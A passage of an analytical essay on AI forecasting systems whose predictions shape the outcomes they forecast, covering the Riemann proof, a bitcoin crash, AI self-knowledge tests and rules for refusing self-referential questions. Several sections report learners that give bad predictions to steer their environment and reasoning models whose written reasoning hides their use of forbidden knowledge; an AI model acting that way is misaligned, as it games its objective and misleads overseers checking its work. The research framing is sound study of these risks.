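The 3% for everyone else may be too low. OpenAI's models were also producing major results, and one of them was the starting point of Alpöge's timeline. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he said it was far from ready. So the hypothesis might have been settled fairly soon without Claude, but probably not by the end of the year.

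Claude made a forecast of this kind, which thezvi reproduces. It put the chance of success within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". It isn't clear when Claude was asked, but if the 40 days ran to the end of the year, they began just after Alpöge released the proof. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question as evidence that a proof might already exist. People often ask about an event because something has made it seem likely, so an oracle that ignores this is leaving out relevant information.

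Pessimism about AI may also have contributed. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who observed that models tend to underestimate their own capabilities. Ball assumed this was because they had learned from so much web text about ChatGPT. A model trained on descriptions of its predecessors would be particularly weak on questions where its own abilities matter.

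All of this concerns the effect of presence. Claude's work changed the answer, but nothing suggests that any forecast by Claude did. A forecast could have, though. AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing on such problems, according to estimates in Globes. If an executive had consulted Claude before approving the next attempt, an answer of 0.05% might have led the company to spend the money elsewhere, which would have helped make the forecast come true.

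The proof then changed forecasts about other problems. Within about a week, the price on a real-money market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. thezvi thought this was an overreaction, but that 5% had been too low. Traders had concluded from what they learned about AI's abilities that an AI might settle P versus NP as well, though they had learned nothing new about the problem itself.

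### A bad week for bitcoin

Suppose somebody had asked a leading model from Anthropic or OpenAI on December 1, 2026, "What will bitcoin cost at the end of the week?"

On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that quantum computers couldn't break, citing recent discoveries by AI companies. The next day the price of Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to prove who owns which coins, fell by as much as 14%. CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* attributed the fall to the warning. So did a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *Bitcoin hits two-year low as AI, quantum concerns rattle crypto*.

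On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their discoveries. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". Bitcoin had already lost much of its value by then, so the statement can't have caused the main fall. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), bitcoin rose briefly from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The statement may have reassured some traders, since the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

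The table starts in September, when Frances's *Prediction Market Odds Put Bitcoin's 2026 Peak Near $97,000* (2026) described a calmer market. Several of the later prices come from The Block's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Price of one bitcoin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 24 | $84,151 | Frances |
| December 2, the day of the NSA's warning | More than $59,000 | CBS News |
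| December 3 | Below $50,800 at its lowest | The Straits Times |
| December 4 | Below $49,000 | The Block |
| December 5, before the afternoon | About $41,000 at its lowest | The Block |
| December 5, 4:30 p.m. in New York | $43,560 | The Block |

Bitcoin lost about 26% in the three days after the warning. It had already lost about 30% between late September and the warning, so other causes were clearly at work. The Bloomberg report mentions a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance, withdrawals from bitcoin funds and investors selling at a loss to reduce their tax bills, but none of these explains why the price dropped so sharply on December 3. Other price moves that day also suggest that the warning had an effect. Shares in the crypto exchange Coinbase fell about 10%, while shares in Cloudflare, an internet security company, rose 12.5%. The warning probably caused a large part of the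 26% drop, but nobody can say exactly how much.

To forecast the weekend's price on December 1, a model would have had to know or guess what unreleased models had found and when the government would mention it. The companies say they consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". Past prices can often stand in for an oracle's influence, but not here, because traders couldn't have allowed for a discovery they didn't know about.

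The dependence was much weaker for another question about the same price. On September 24, the prediction market Kalshi gave bitcoin about an even chance of passing $100,000 in 2026. By December 2, the price would have had to rise nearly 70% within a month to get there, so the answer would almost certainly be no, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI had found.

The weaknesses were in a sense answers, since models had produced them when researchers tested the models on cryptography. But nobody had asked those models about bitcoin, so for the bitcoin question this was an effect of presence.

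If the public models had had access to the secret, their answers could easily have affected prices. Suppose a model had information about the discoveries and the planned warning, and honestly raised its estimate of a 25% fall that week from 2% to 40%. Traders who noticed the jump would have sold before the government said anything, and some would have guessed why. The only way to avoid leaking a national security secret would have been for the model to give a bad forecast.

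Warnings about bitcoin's security may also help prevent what they warn about. Binance began moving coins to new addresses whose public keys had never appeared on the blockchain, which makes the coins harder to attack. River, another bitcoin company, started moving about 32,000 coins for the same reason. Nine bitcoin developers said they aimed to draft proposals for quantum-resistant signatures by the end of January. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an analyst who described bitcoin's price as "a prediction market" on whether such an upgrade would arrive in time. So if a trusted oracle gave a high probability that thieves would break bitcoin's signatures by 2030, its forecast might be self-defeating.

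### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer might ask its own model, "How much better will next year's base model be?" A base model is the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a system learns to predict text. Developers track the model's progress by its *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published the record of this loss for its own models, measured on the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published the same month, the evaluation organisation METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate the loss to the amount of computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

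The sevenfold figure doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI's work, since better ideas from human researchers would have the same effect. OpenAI's post is more explicit about the future, raising the possibility that AI would bring a rapid succession of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it had in mathematics.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gives more direct evidence of what AI can contribute by testing how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, the model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 experts on each task. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results are good evidence that a model could speed up research,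 but they don't measure how much any developer's progress came from using one.

The missing figure matters a great deal to a forecast. Call the average yearly fall in the loss from 2022 through 2025 one unit, so that the recent pace is seven units a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI's own work accounts for three of the seven. Forecasts for next year then differ as follows:

- A forecaster who extends the trend from 2022 through 2025 expects a fall of one unit.
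- One who uses the recent pace but removes AI's contribution expects four.
- One who simply extends the recent pace expects seven.
- One who expects AI's contribution to double expects ten.

The forecaster who simply extends the recent pace has included AI's present contribution, perhaps without realising it, much as the compilers of tide tables included the moon's gravity. But the method misses any growth in that contribution. If AI is getting better at research as fast as *TasteVal* suggests, this omission could be serious. (AI's contribution needn't grow as fast as its test results, because experiments also need computing power, time and data.)

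Answers to questions about AI progress could also have a substantial effect on the outcome. A research team might ask the model which of two training methods will lower the loss more, then give all its compute to the method the model predicts will do better. If that method works, it goes into the next base model, and the team may never find out whether the other would have worked better. The same could happen with a question that sounds like a pure forecast, such as "Which method will next year's model use?" If the model is trusted, any of several answers could come true once given, because its users decide which method to use.

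### The NSA, Congress and a developer's bill

The NSA's warning was a policy decision that AI systems had helped to cause. Somebody could have asked in November, "Will the US government tell its agencies to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption before 2027?" The answer depended on what Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models found, and on the companies' choice to report it promptly. Governments had already expected for years that quantum computers would threaten older encryption, so AI's discoveries seem to have determined the policy's urgency and timing more than its direction.

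The chain of causes is longer for the test question "Will the US Congress pass an AI safety law by the end of 2027?" In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and organisations that evaluate models would need no licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

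Anyone who asks Claude this question is therefore asking about a debate whose result its developer is trying to shape. Claude contributes to that effort even if it wrote none of the bill, because its commercial success gives Anthropic money and makes policymakers in Washington more willing to listen to the company. The direction of the effect is unclear, because a bill that industry can accept might make it easier to pass some law, or it might divide supporters of the stricter bill so that neither passes. The answer could also depend on whether the person asking would count Anthropic's version as a "safety law".

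The effect of Anthropic's lobbying on the probability is hard to estimate. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may well matter more, though a bill would still normally need President Trump's signature. Other AI companies would have lobbied even if Anthropic hadn't existed. A forecaster who overlooked the leaked bill might not be far wrong, but overlooking Claude's part in the Riemann proof would have meant missing the main cause.

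AI systems already make forecasts of this kind. A 2026 forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus asked whether the United States would enact an AI safety law or executive order that year, and it allowed entrants to use bots. A bot built on Claude or GPT could have forecast the regulation of its own developer. A single bot's entry would hardly affect Congress, but a forecast that many congressional staff consulted might, for instance, persuade them that a bill had no chance and wasn't worth their time.

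### *AI 2027* and its readers

The clearest example of a published AI forecast reaching policymakers is the human-written *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues released in April 2025. In it, AI takes over more and more of AI research while the United States and China race each other. In one ending the race continues and AI kills everyone, and in the other the leading American developer slows down and keeps control.

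The following month, US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the forecast. It therefore reached someone with the power to affect what it described, though this doesn't show that it changed any decision. In the same interview, Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might not pause.

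His reply illustrates why it is hard to tell whether such a forecast makes its predicted outcome more or less likely. Readers who fear losing control of AI may support a slowdown, which would make the scenario's catastrophe less likely, while those who fear losing to China may want to go faster, which would make the race more like the one in the scenario. *AI 2027* could have both effects, and counting its readers wouldn't show which was larger.

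Of these cases, *AI 2027* comes closest to an effect of the answer, because policymakers read the forecast itself. It had hardly any effect of presence, because the forecasters had no AI system on the scale of Claude or ChatGPT. An oracle asked the same question, "When will AI take over AI research?", could have both effects. Its answer might influence governments and investors, and its own work in the laboratory might bring the date forward.

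## Tests of whether language models count themselves in, or can leave themselves out

AI systems now forecast well enough that people have good reason to act on their predictions. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang of Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The contest doesn't necessarily attract the best human forecasters. But in July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. (The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate.)

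The remaining weaknesses, on conditional questions and AI progress, matter here. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. The institute ran that test about a year earlier. AIs and top human forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year, and an oracle's own influence on AI progress may be large.

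When a question has a betting market, a model can get much of its accuracy from the market price. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price they were given. Copying the price is a sensible way to forecast, but it leaves out the effect of the model's own answer, which nobody has seen yet.

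Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, thinks AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on markets because some of his customers use it when they trade, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

### What models know about themselves

A model could deliberately allow for its influence if it had information about how it behaves and what it tells other users. The newest tests suggest that models have very little information about themselves, though they have a fair amount about AI systems in general.

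Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict how its own rate would vary from one situation to another. They tested twelve models, counting versions with and without extra reasoning separately. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 would be none.

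Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation between their answers about themselves and their behaviour to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35. The largest models were no better at describing themselves than the small ones. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent.

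Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

Other researchers have asked whether a model has access to information about its own workings that an outsider couldn't learn by watching it. They usually test this by training two models on the same records of one model's behaviour and checking whether that model predicts itself better than the other does. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports none for two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on its own behaviour and on the other's.

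*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a more encouraging experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. They trained models to make choices according to random preferences, then asked the models how much weight they gave to each consideration. The answers correlated at about 0.5 with the true weights, which the models couldn't have guessed from common sense. But the models may have learned a fact about themselves during training without observing their own decisions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on private access mixed.

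An oracle's influence depends on who is using it and how, so knowing its situation would help it at least as much as knowing its habits. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the best models in 2024 were much worse than humans at recognising their own outputs or the setting they were running in. Those models are too old for the results to show what current ones can do.

None of these tests asked a model to predict its own forecasts. If the results carry over, a model forecasting bitcoin would think about "AI systems" and what they tell traders from the outside, much as Byrnes's self-unaware oracle would model the famous oracle in Mexico. That might be good enough, because a good theory of AI in general also covers much of what any one model does. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, the average behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.53 with a given model's behaviour.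 Such a theory would be least useful for a question like "What will you answer tomorrow?", where the details of one model matter most.

### An experiment on readers

No published experiment appears to vary what a model is told about who will read its forecast. Such an experiment would cost little to run, and *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) shows how to do it. It gave AI agents identical financial data and asked whether the data could predict returns, changing only a sentence about earlier research. Opus answered yes 32% of the time when the sentence was sceptical, 46% without the sentence and 61% when it was optimistic. Terra's rate rose from 34% with the sceptical sentence to 87% with the optimistic one.

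The simplest test of how a model accounts for its readers' reactions would use the invented bank whose risk of failure is 4% plus 0.6 points for every point in the published forecast. The prompt would include this rule and explain that the risk is 4% if nobody publishes a forecast. In half the trials it would add that the model's forecast will stay sealed until the year is over, and in the other half that a newspaper will print it tomorrow. The sealed forecast should be 4%, while the printed one would show how the model accounts for those reactions. The table also gives the answers for the city that may run short of water, where the risk is 90% without a forecast and falls by 0.8 points for every point in the published one.

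| How the model treats its readers | Bank | Water shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 4% | 90% |
| Allows for their reaction to that first forecast | 6.4% | 18% |
| Allows for their reaction to the revised forecast too | 7.8% | 75.6% |
| Finds the forecast that stays correct | 10% | 50% |
| Picks the forecast with the best expected squared penalty | 0% | 50% |

The city case checks whether a model is only responding to suggestion in the prompt. In the experiment with financial data, the optimistic sentence made agents more likely to report a signal even when the data contained none. A model that raised its forecasts whenever the prompt mentioned readers might do well on the bank case, but it would get the city case wrong.

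In another version, the newspaper could be about to print a forecast from a different system that has always been right. The correct answer for the bank is still 10%. A model that gave 10% here but 4% when its own forecast was going to be printed would be accounting for the effect of another system's forecast but not for the effect of its own.

Spelling out the rule turns this test partly into an algebra exercise. A model might solve it and still not account for its readers' reactions when somebody asks it to forecast the price of bitcoin. So researchers should also add the sentence about readers to real questions, without mentioning how the readers might react. Nobody would know the correct bitcoin forecast, but if adding the sentence changed that forecast and not the predicted time of the next eclipse, it would suggest that the model was accounting for its readers' reactions.

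### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model does count itself in, its users might want to tell it not to. The closest evidence comes from economists, who want to test models on past events and so need them to ignore what happened afterward.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, although its training data ran to October 2023. They asked it for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and checked whether its answers fell on the right side of 2.5%. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), GPT-4o was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right only 40% of the time.

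Repeating the instruction in the user's message had more effect. GPT-4o then refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right for 69% of the rest. This looks more like obedience, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from the answers alone whether a model has set its knowledge aside or is playing the part of a less informed forecaster, since both could give exactly the same answers. The same problem arises if developers train a model to forget and then check only what it says.

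Hiding the subject of a question didn't reliably work either. When the researchers removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a transcript of a company's call with investors, GPT-4o still identified the company as Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tried a similar instruction on nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 477 forecasting questions. Some had resolved before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the answers, and the others resolved afterwards. Human forecasters had found the two sets about equally hard, so telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 should have made them equally accurate on both. It closed 48% of the gap in accuracy.

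The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models' training data contains so much about elections and wars.

When Li and colleagues asked for written reasoning, models trained specifically to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others, 0.097 against 0.067 in the squared penalty. Yet 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't refer to anything after the cut-off, so someone checking it would have thought the instruction had worked.

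Changing the model is more promising than instructing it. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains separate models on text up to a given year, so each one lacks later knowledge. In a trading test, a version that had seen later text earned about a sixth more than one that hadn't, which suggests how much hindsight can inflate a forecaster's results. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) instead amplifies patterns inside a model that are linked to awareness of the date. This reduces the use of later knowledge, but strong amplification makes the model worse in general. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) adjusts a model's output while it is answering. It argues that making models unlearn the facts would be impractical, because each model would need separate treatment for every share and every date.

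### "Answer as if you did not exist"

Telling a model to answer as if the oracle didn't exist is like telling it to ignore everything after 2010, because in both cases it has to disregard something that has shaped what it knows. A widely used oracle will have affected the prices, polls and news in its training data, and an instruction in the prompt doesn't remove those effects. The oracle's forecast could reflect them even if neither the answer nor the reasoning mentioned the oracle.

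The comparison works less well for the effect of the model's own answer. GPT-4o failed because the growth figures were in its training data, but no model has been trained on what happens after an answer it hasn't given yet, so it has no memory to suppress. Leaving this effect out may be easy, and a model that never accounts for its readers does so by default.

Making a model forget an AI system would not help it estimate the effect of that system's presence. If Claude had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a forecaster estimating when it would have been proved without Claude would need to know what Claude contributed and judge how long other people and systems would have taken. A model that had forgotten Claude would still have the proof in its data, and might credit it to mathematicians working alone. A model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would describe a world without ChatGPT,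 but it would also lack information about several years of wars, elections and interest rates.

The result is also harder to check. Lopez-Lira and colleagues could compare GPT-4o's answers with official figures, but there is no record of what bitcoin would have cost without the oracle.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI told to pretend it agrees with people who expect very fast AI progress just gives higher estimates on every question about AI, without really working out the implications. An oracle that had to imagine its own absence might similarly lower all its forecasts of AI progress a bit.

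### Other models as near-copies

Even a perfect answer to "What if you did not exist?" might differ little from an ordinary forecast, because other models could be telling people much the same thing. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors (the forecast minus the outcome, 1 or 0) was 0.77.

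If the three models are about equally accurate, a correlation of 0.77 makes their average about as useful as that of 1.2 independent forecasters (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)). The models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, but the correlation was almost the same, at 0.78, when Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three got right with extreme confidence.

This figure overstates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will make identical errors on every toss, although neither has done anything wrong. Good forecasters also make similar errors when real events surprise them. Comparing the forecasts themselves would better test whether models act like copies.

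There is less evidence about newer models. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches. They report that such models differ in calibration and self-knowledge "even when their predictions do not".

If models do give similar forecasts, an oracle asked about bitcoin has to account for its rivals' users as well as its own. Its draft answer is then a rough guide to the rivals' forecasts, much as it would be to the forecasts of its own copies.

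Spiro also looked for signs that models had influenced human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus crowd's forecast at the end of October 2022 with its forecast in early February 2023. The crowd's forecasts tended to move towards those of the three models, with a correlation of 0.20. But this could happen without any influence, because the models' forecasts were often close to the truth and crowds move towards the truth as news comes in. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7% away from them to 7.3% towards them.

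The study found no clear influence, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its best estimate. Metaculus users were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. The crowd's forecast is also a median, which barely moves if only a few people copy the models. The three models came out after February 2023, so nobody could have consulted them at the time. Now that AIs win the Metaculus Cup, forecasters have much more reason to follow them, so the same study might give a different result today.

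### Learners that exploit their own influence

A model that knows little about itself could still learn to steer events if its training rewarded it for doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a very small example in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round, so the program can make its later predictions more accurate by giving a bad one now.

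Under ordinary training, which corrects each error as it occurs, the program did not use this opportunity. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop without changing how they scored the predictions. They trained many copies side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that had made their own task easier tended to score well, so they spread, and the bad prediction became common.

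An outer loop wasn't always necessary. In a second test, Krueger and colleagues had a program play a game in which one move gave a larger immediate reward and the other improved the next round. They trained it with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, to maximize only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, the program still chose the second move 80% to 90% of the time.

They also simulated a news site that recommends articles. The outer loop made the recommendations more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster. The extra change appeared only in programs that were already more than 60% accurate, so less accurate programs would have seemed safe.

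Their remedy was to keep moving each program between copies of its environment, so that a different program benefited from its influence. This largely worked in the two small tests but not on the simulated news site. It would be even harder to do with an oracle, because there are no copies of the world economy to move it between.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that economic competition might also select for systems that exploit their influence. No published experiment appears to have found a large language model distorting its forecasts to make the world more predictable.

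How forecasting companies improve their systems affects the risk. According to Hindustan Times, startups rerun their bots on past events, using only data from before each event, and learn from the mistakes. Like any training on past events, this doesn't reward influence. (It may reward memory if the event happened before the model's training data ended.)

For live forecasts, by contrast, the market works rather like Krueger and colleagues' outer loop if customers move to the company with the best record and developers copy the most successful systems. The reward for influence must be tiny while few people act on the forecasts, but it would grow as people staked more money on them.

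## What a ban on questions about the oracle could mean, and what each version would exclude

An oracle can't improve its score by steering an outcome that nobody asks it to forecast, so its operators might have it refuse questions where it has influence. Those questions are hard to define. Operators could define the ban by a question's wording, its topic, what causes the outcome, or how much the outcome would change with the oracle's reply.

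### Four rules and eight questions

As rules, the four versions are:

- By wording: the oracle refuses any question that names it or its answers.
- By topic: it refuses any question about AI, its developer or its users.
- By cause: it refuses any question whose outcome it affects, whether through its presence or its answer.
- By sensitivity: it refuses any question whose correct answer would shift by more than a set amount depending on what it says.

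The sensitivity rule needs a measure of the shift. For the probability of an event, one can take the reaction function and subtract its lowest value from its highest. The bank with q(p) = 0.04 + 0.6p has a 4% risk of failure if the oracle announces 0% and a 64% risk if it announces 100%, so the shift is 60 percentage points. (This is a close relative of performative power.)

The table applies the rules to the eight test questions, assuming a public oracle with a billion users. The limit is 10 percentage points for a probability and 10% for a price or a sum of money, and negligible effects don't count.

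| Question | Wording | Topic | Cause | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is the next solar eclipse? | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| How much rain next month? | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| What will a 1% rise in income tax do? | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Probably answer |
| What will bitcoin cost at the end of the month? | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Who will win the 2028 election? | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Depends on the race and the audience |
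| Will Congress pass an AI safety law? | Answer | Refuse | Refuse | Probably answer |
| Will anyone settle P versus NP by 2030? | Answer | Answer | Refuse | Probably answer |
| What will you answer tomorrow? | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Depends on the oracle's memory |

Most values in the sensitivity column are guesses. For the election, the earlier estimate was a slope of about −0.08, assuming an even race in which 13% of one candidate's supporters followed the forecast. Moving the forecast from 0% to 100% would change her chance of winning by about 8 points, just under the limit. If twice as many supporters followed it, the oracle would have to refuse the question.

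The last entry needs explaining, because "What will you answer tomorrow?" is the most obviously self-directed of the eight. Suppose the operators have already decided that tomorrow's question will be "What is 17 times 23?" The answer will be 391 whatever the oracle says today. Today's answer can affect tomorrow's only if the oracle remembers it or if giving it changes something that tomorrow's question is about. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe keeps no record of earlier questions, so only the second is possible for that system.

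### Why wording is not enough

The wording rule is attractive because software could apply it without knowing anything about the world, but it excludes only the last question in the table. The obvious repairs are to lengthen the list of forbidden phrases or to have a language model examine what each question means. An argument from the philosophy of language suggests that no repair of this kind can work.

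The philosopher Saul Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, was writing about the liar paradox. In its simplest form this is the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. One might hope that only peculiar sentences cause this trouble, so that a rule of grammar could exclude them. Kripke's counterexample uses two ordinary remarks about Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Jones says that most of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false. Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Suppose that Nixon's other statements about Watergate are half true and half false, and that Jones has said nothing else on the subject. Then:

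1. If Jones's remark is true, most of Nixon's statements are false. Since the others are evenly split, Nixon's remark about Jones must be false. But then Jones has said something false about Watergate, and he has made only one remark.
2. If Jones's remark is false, Nixon's remark about Jones can't also be false, because the false statements would then be in the majority. So it is true, and everything Jones said is true, including the remark that was supposed to be false.

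So neither remark can be consistently true or false. Both are ordinary English, and normally anyone could check Jones's by going through Nixon's statements one at a time. They become paradoxical only because of how many of Nixon's other statements happen to be true, and both speakers may be unaware of that. Kripke concludes that no "sieve" can pick out the bad cases from a sentence's form or meaning. Ordinary statements about truth are "risky" because unfavorable facts can make them paradoxical.

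Even experts can miss this. In a story that Kripke repeats, Bertrand Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and took Moore's "no" to be the only false thing Moore had ever said. Russell apparently hadn't noticed that if everything else Moore said was true, that "no" was paradoxical.

In 2015, the answer to "What will bitcoin cost at the end of the month?" didn't depend on any oracle AI. The answer does depend on an oracle if enough traders follow its forecasts, and may stop depending on that oracle if those traders switch to a rival. A filter that examines only the question must treat all these cases alike, so it will get some of them wrong.

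Facts can even determine whether a question explicitly refers to the oracle. Kripke gives an example of a sentence about whatever appears on a certain line of a certain journal page, where that line contains the sentence itself. Similarly, "What will the world's most popular forecasting system predict about inflation?" is about the oracle if the oracle is the most popular system, and about a competitor otherwise.

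The analogy has important limits. In the unlucky case, Jones's remark has no consistent truth value, whereas bitcoin will have a price at the end of the month that anybody can look up. The oracle's difficulty is in forecasting that price, and a correct forecast exists if the price responds to the forecast without jumps. The nearest equivalent to Jones and Nixon is the bank that a regulator rescues whenever the forecast reaches 50%, because no probability is correct in that case.

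An oracle can also influence a price to any degree, whereas a statement is either paradoxical or not, and a little influence does little harm. But a popular oracle would affect prices routinely, while Kripke's cases need an improbable coincidence. The relevant facts are also harder to find. Someone with a full record of what Jones and Nixon said could work out whether their remarks were paradoxical, but there is no record of what traders would have done after a forecast they never received.

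Kripke also criticises an older remedy that resembles the ranked queries from complexity theory. The logician Alfred Tarski arranged languages in levels, so that a statement about truth could concern only statements at lower levels. But a person who says "Everything Nixon said about Watergate is false" can't know how high a level to choose, because Nixon's own statements may have been about whether other people's statements were true. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's former lawyer, makes that remark and Nixon says the same about Dean. No choice of levels lets each remark cover the other. Yet people can often tell who is right. For example, if Dean has made even one true statement about Watergate, Nixon's remark is false.

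Two popular oracles that forecast the same market each have to allow for what the other tells traders. They are in the position of Dean and Nixon in Kripke's example, where each man makes a claim about everything the other says about Watergate, so each claim would have to rank above the other. If the operators ranked the oracles and let each one consider only the forecasts of those below it, the lower oracle would have to ignore the higher one and would get the price wrong.

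### Harmless questions that name the oracle

The wording rule also excludes harmless questions, such as "How much electricity do you use?" Self-reference does not always cause trouble. Kripke gives the name Jack to the sentence "Jack is short", which makes the sentence about itself, and it is true because it is only three words long.

A careful operator ought to ask some of the refused questions. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, one contributor suggested starting each question with "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy", which is an instruction about the oracle itself. (Another objected that 100 kWh is enough to create a new entity that does the rest of the work.) A third said that safety also depends on things like the oracle's design, what it already knows and what people do with its answers, and concluded that the same question could be safe in one context and unsafe in another,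 which is close to Kripke's point.

For some theoretical designs, a ban on questions about the oracle would exclude every question. The formal oracle in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* answers only whether a certain predictor gives a certain observation a probability above some number. That predictor consults the oracle, so every query is indirectly about a system that contains the oracle.

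### What counts as the oracle

All four rules mention "the oracle", but it isn't obvious what that covers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* discusses this problem for a different rule, one that keeps the oracle in its box and so has to specify what must stay there. The paper lists the physical machine, copies of the oracle's code, slightly modified copies, any code that functions similarly, and any set of smaller programs that together behave as the oracle would. Elsewhere it adds that systems with similar goals might count. Each of these terms would need a definition precise enough for a machine to follow, and the paper doesn't provide any.

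A narrow definition of "the oracle" makes the ban easy to evade. If the term means one machine, a user can ask what a copy in another data centre will say tomorrow and learn the same thing. If it covers only exact copies, a successor with even a small update falls outside the definition, and questions about it are allowed.

A definition by behaviour can instead include too much. An almanac gives the same eclipse times as the oracle, so whoever writes the definition has to specify which behaviour matters and how similar it must be. If similar forecasts are enough, rival models probably count too, since their errors are strongly correlated, and a ban on naming the oracle would then cover much of the AI industry.

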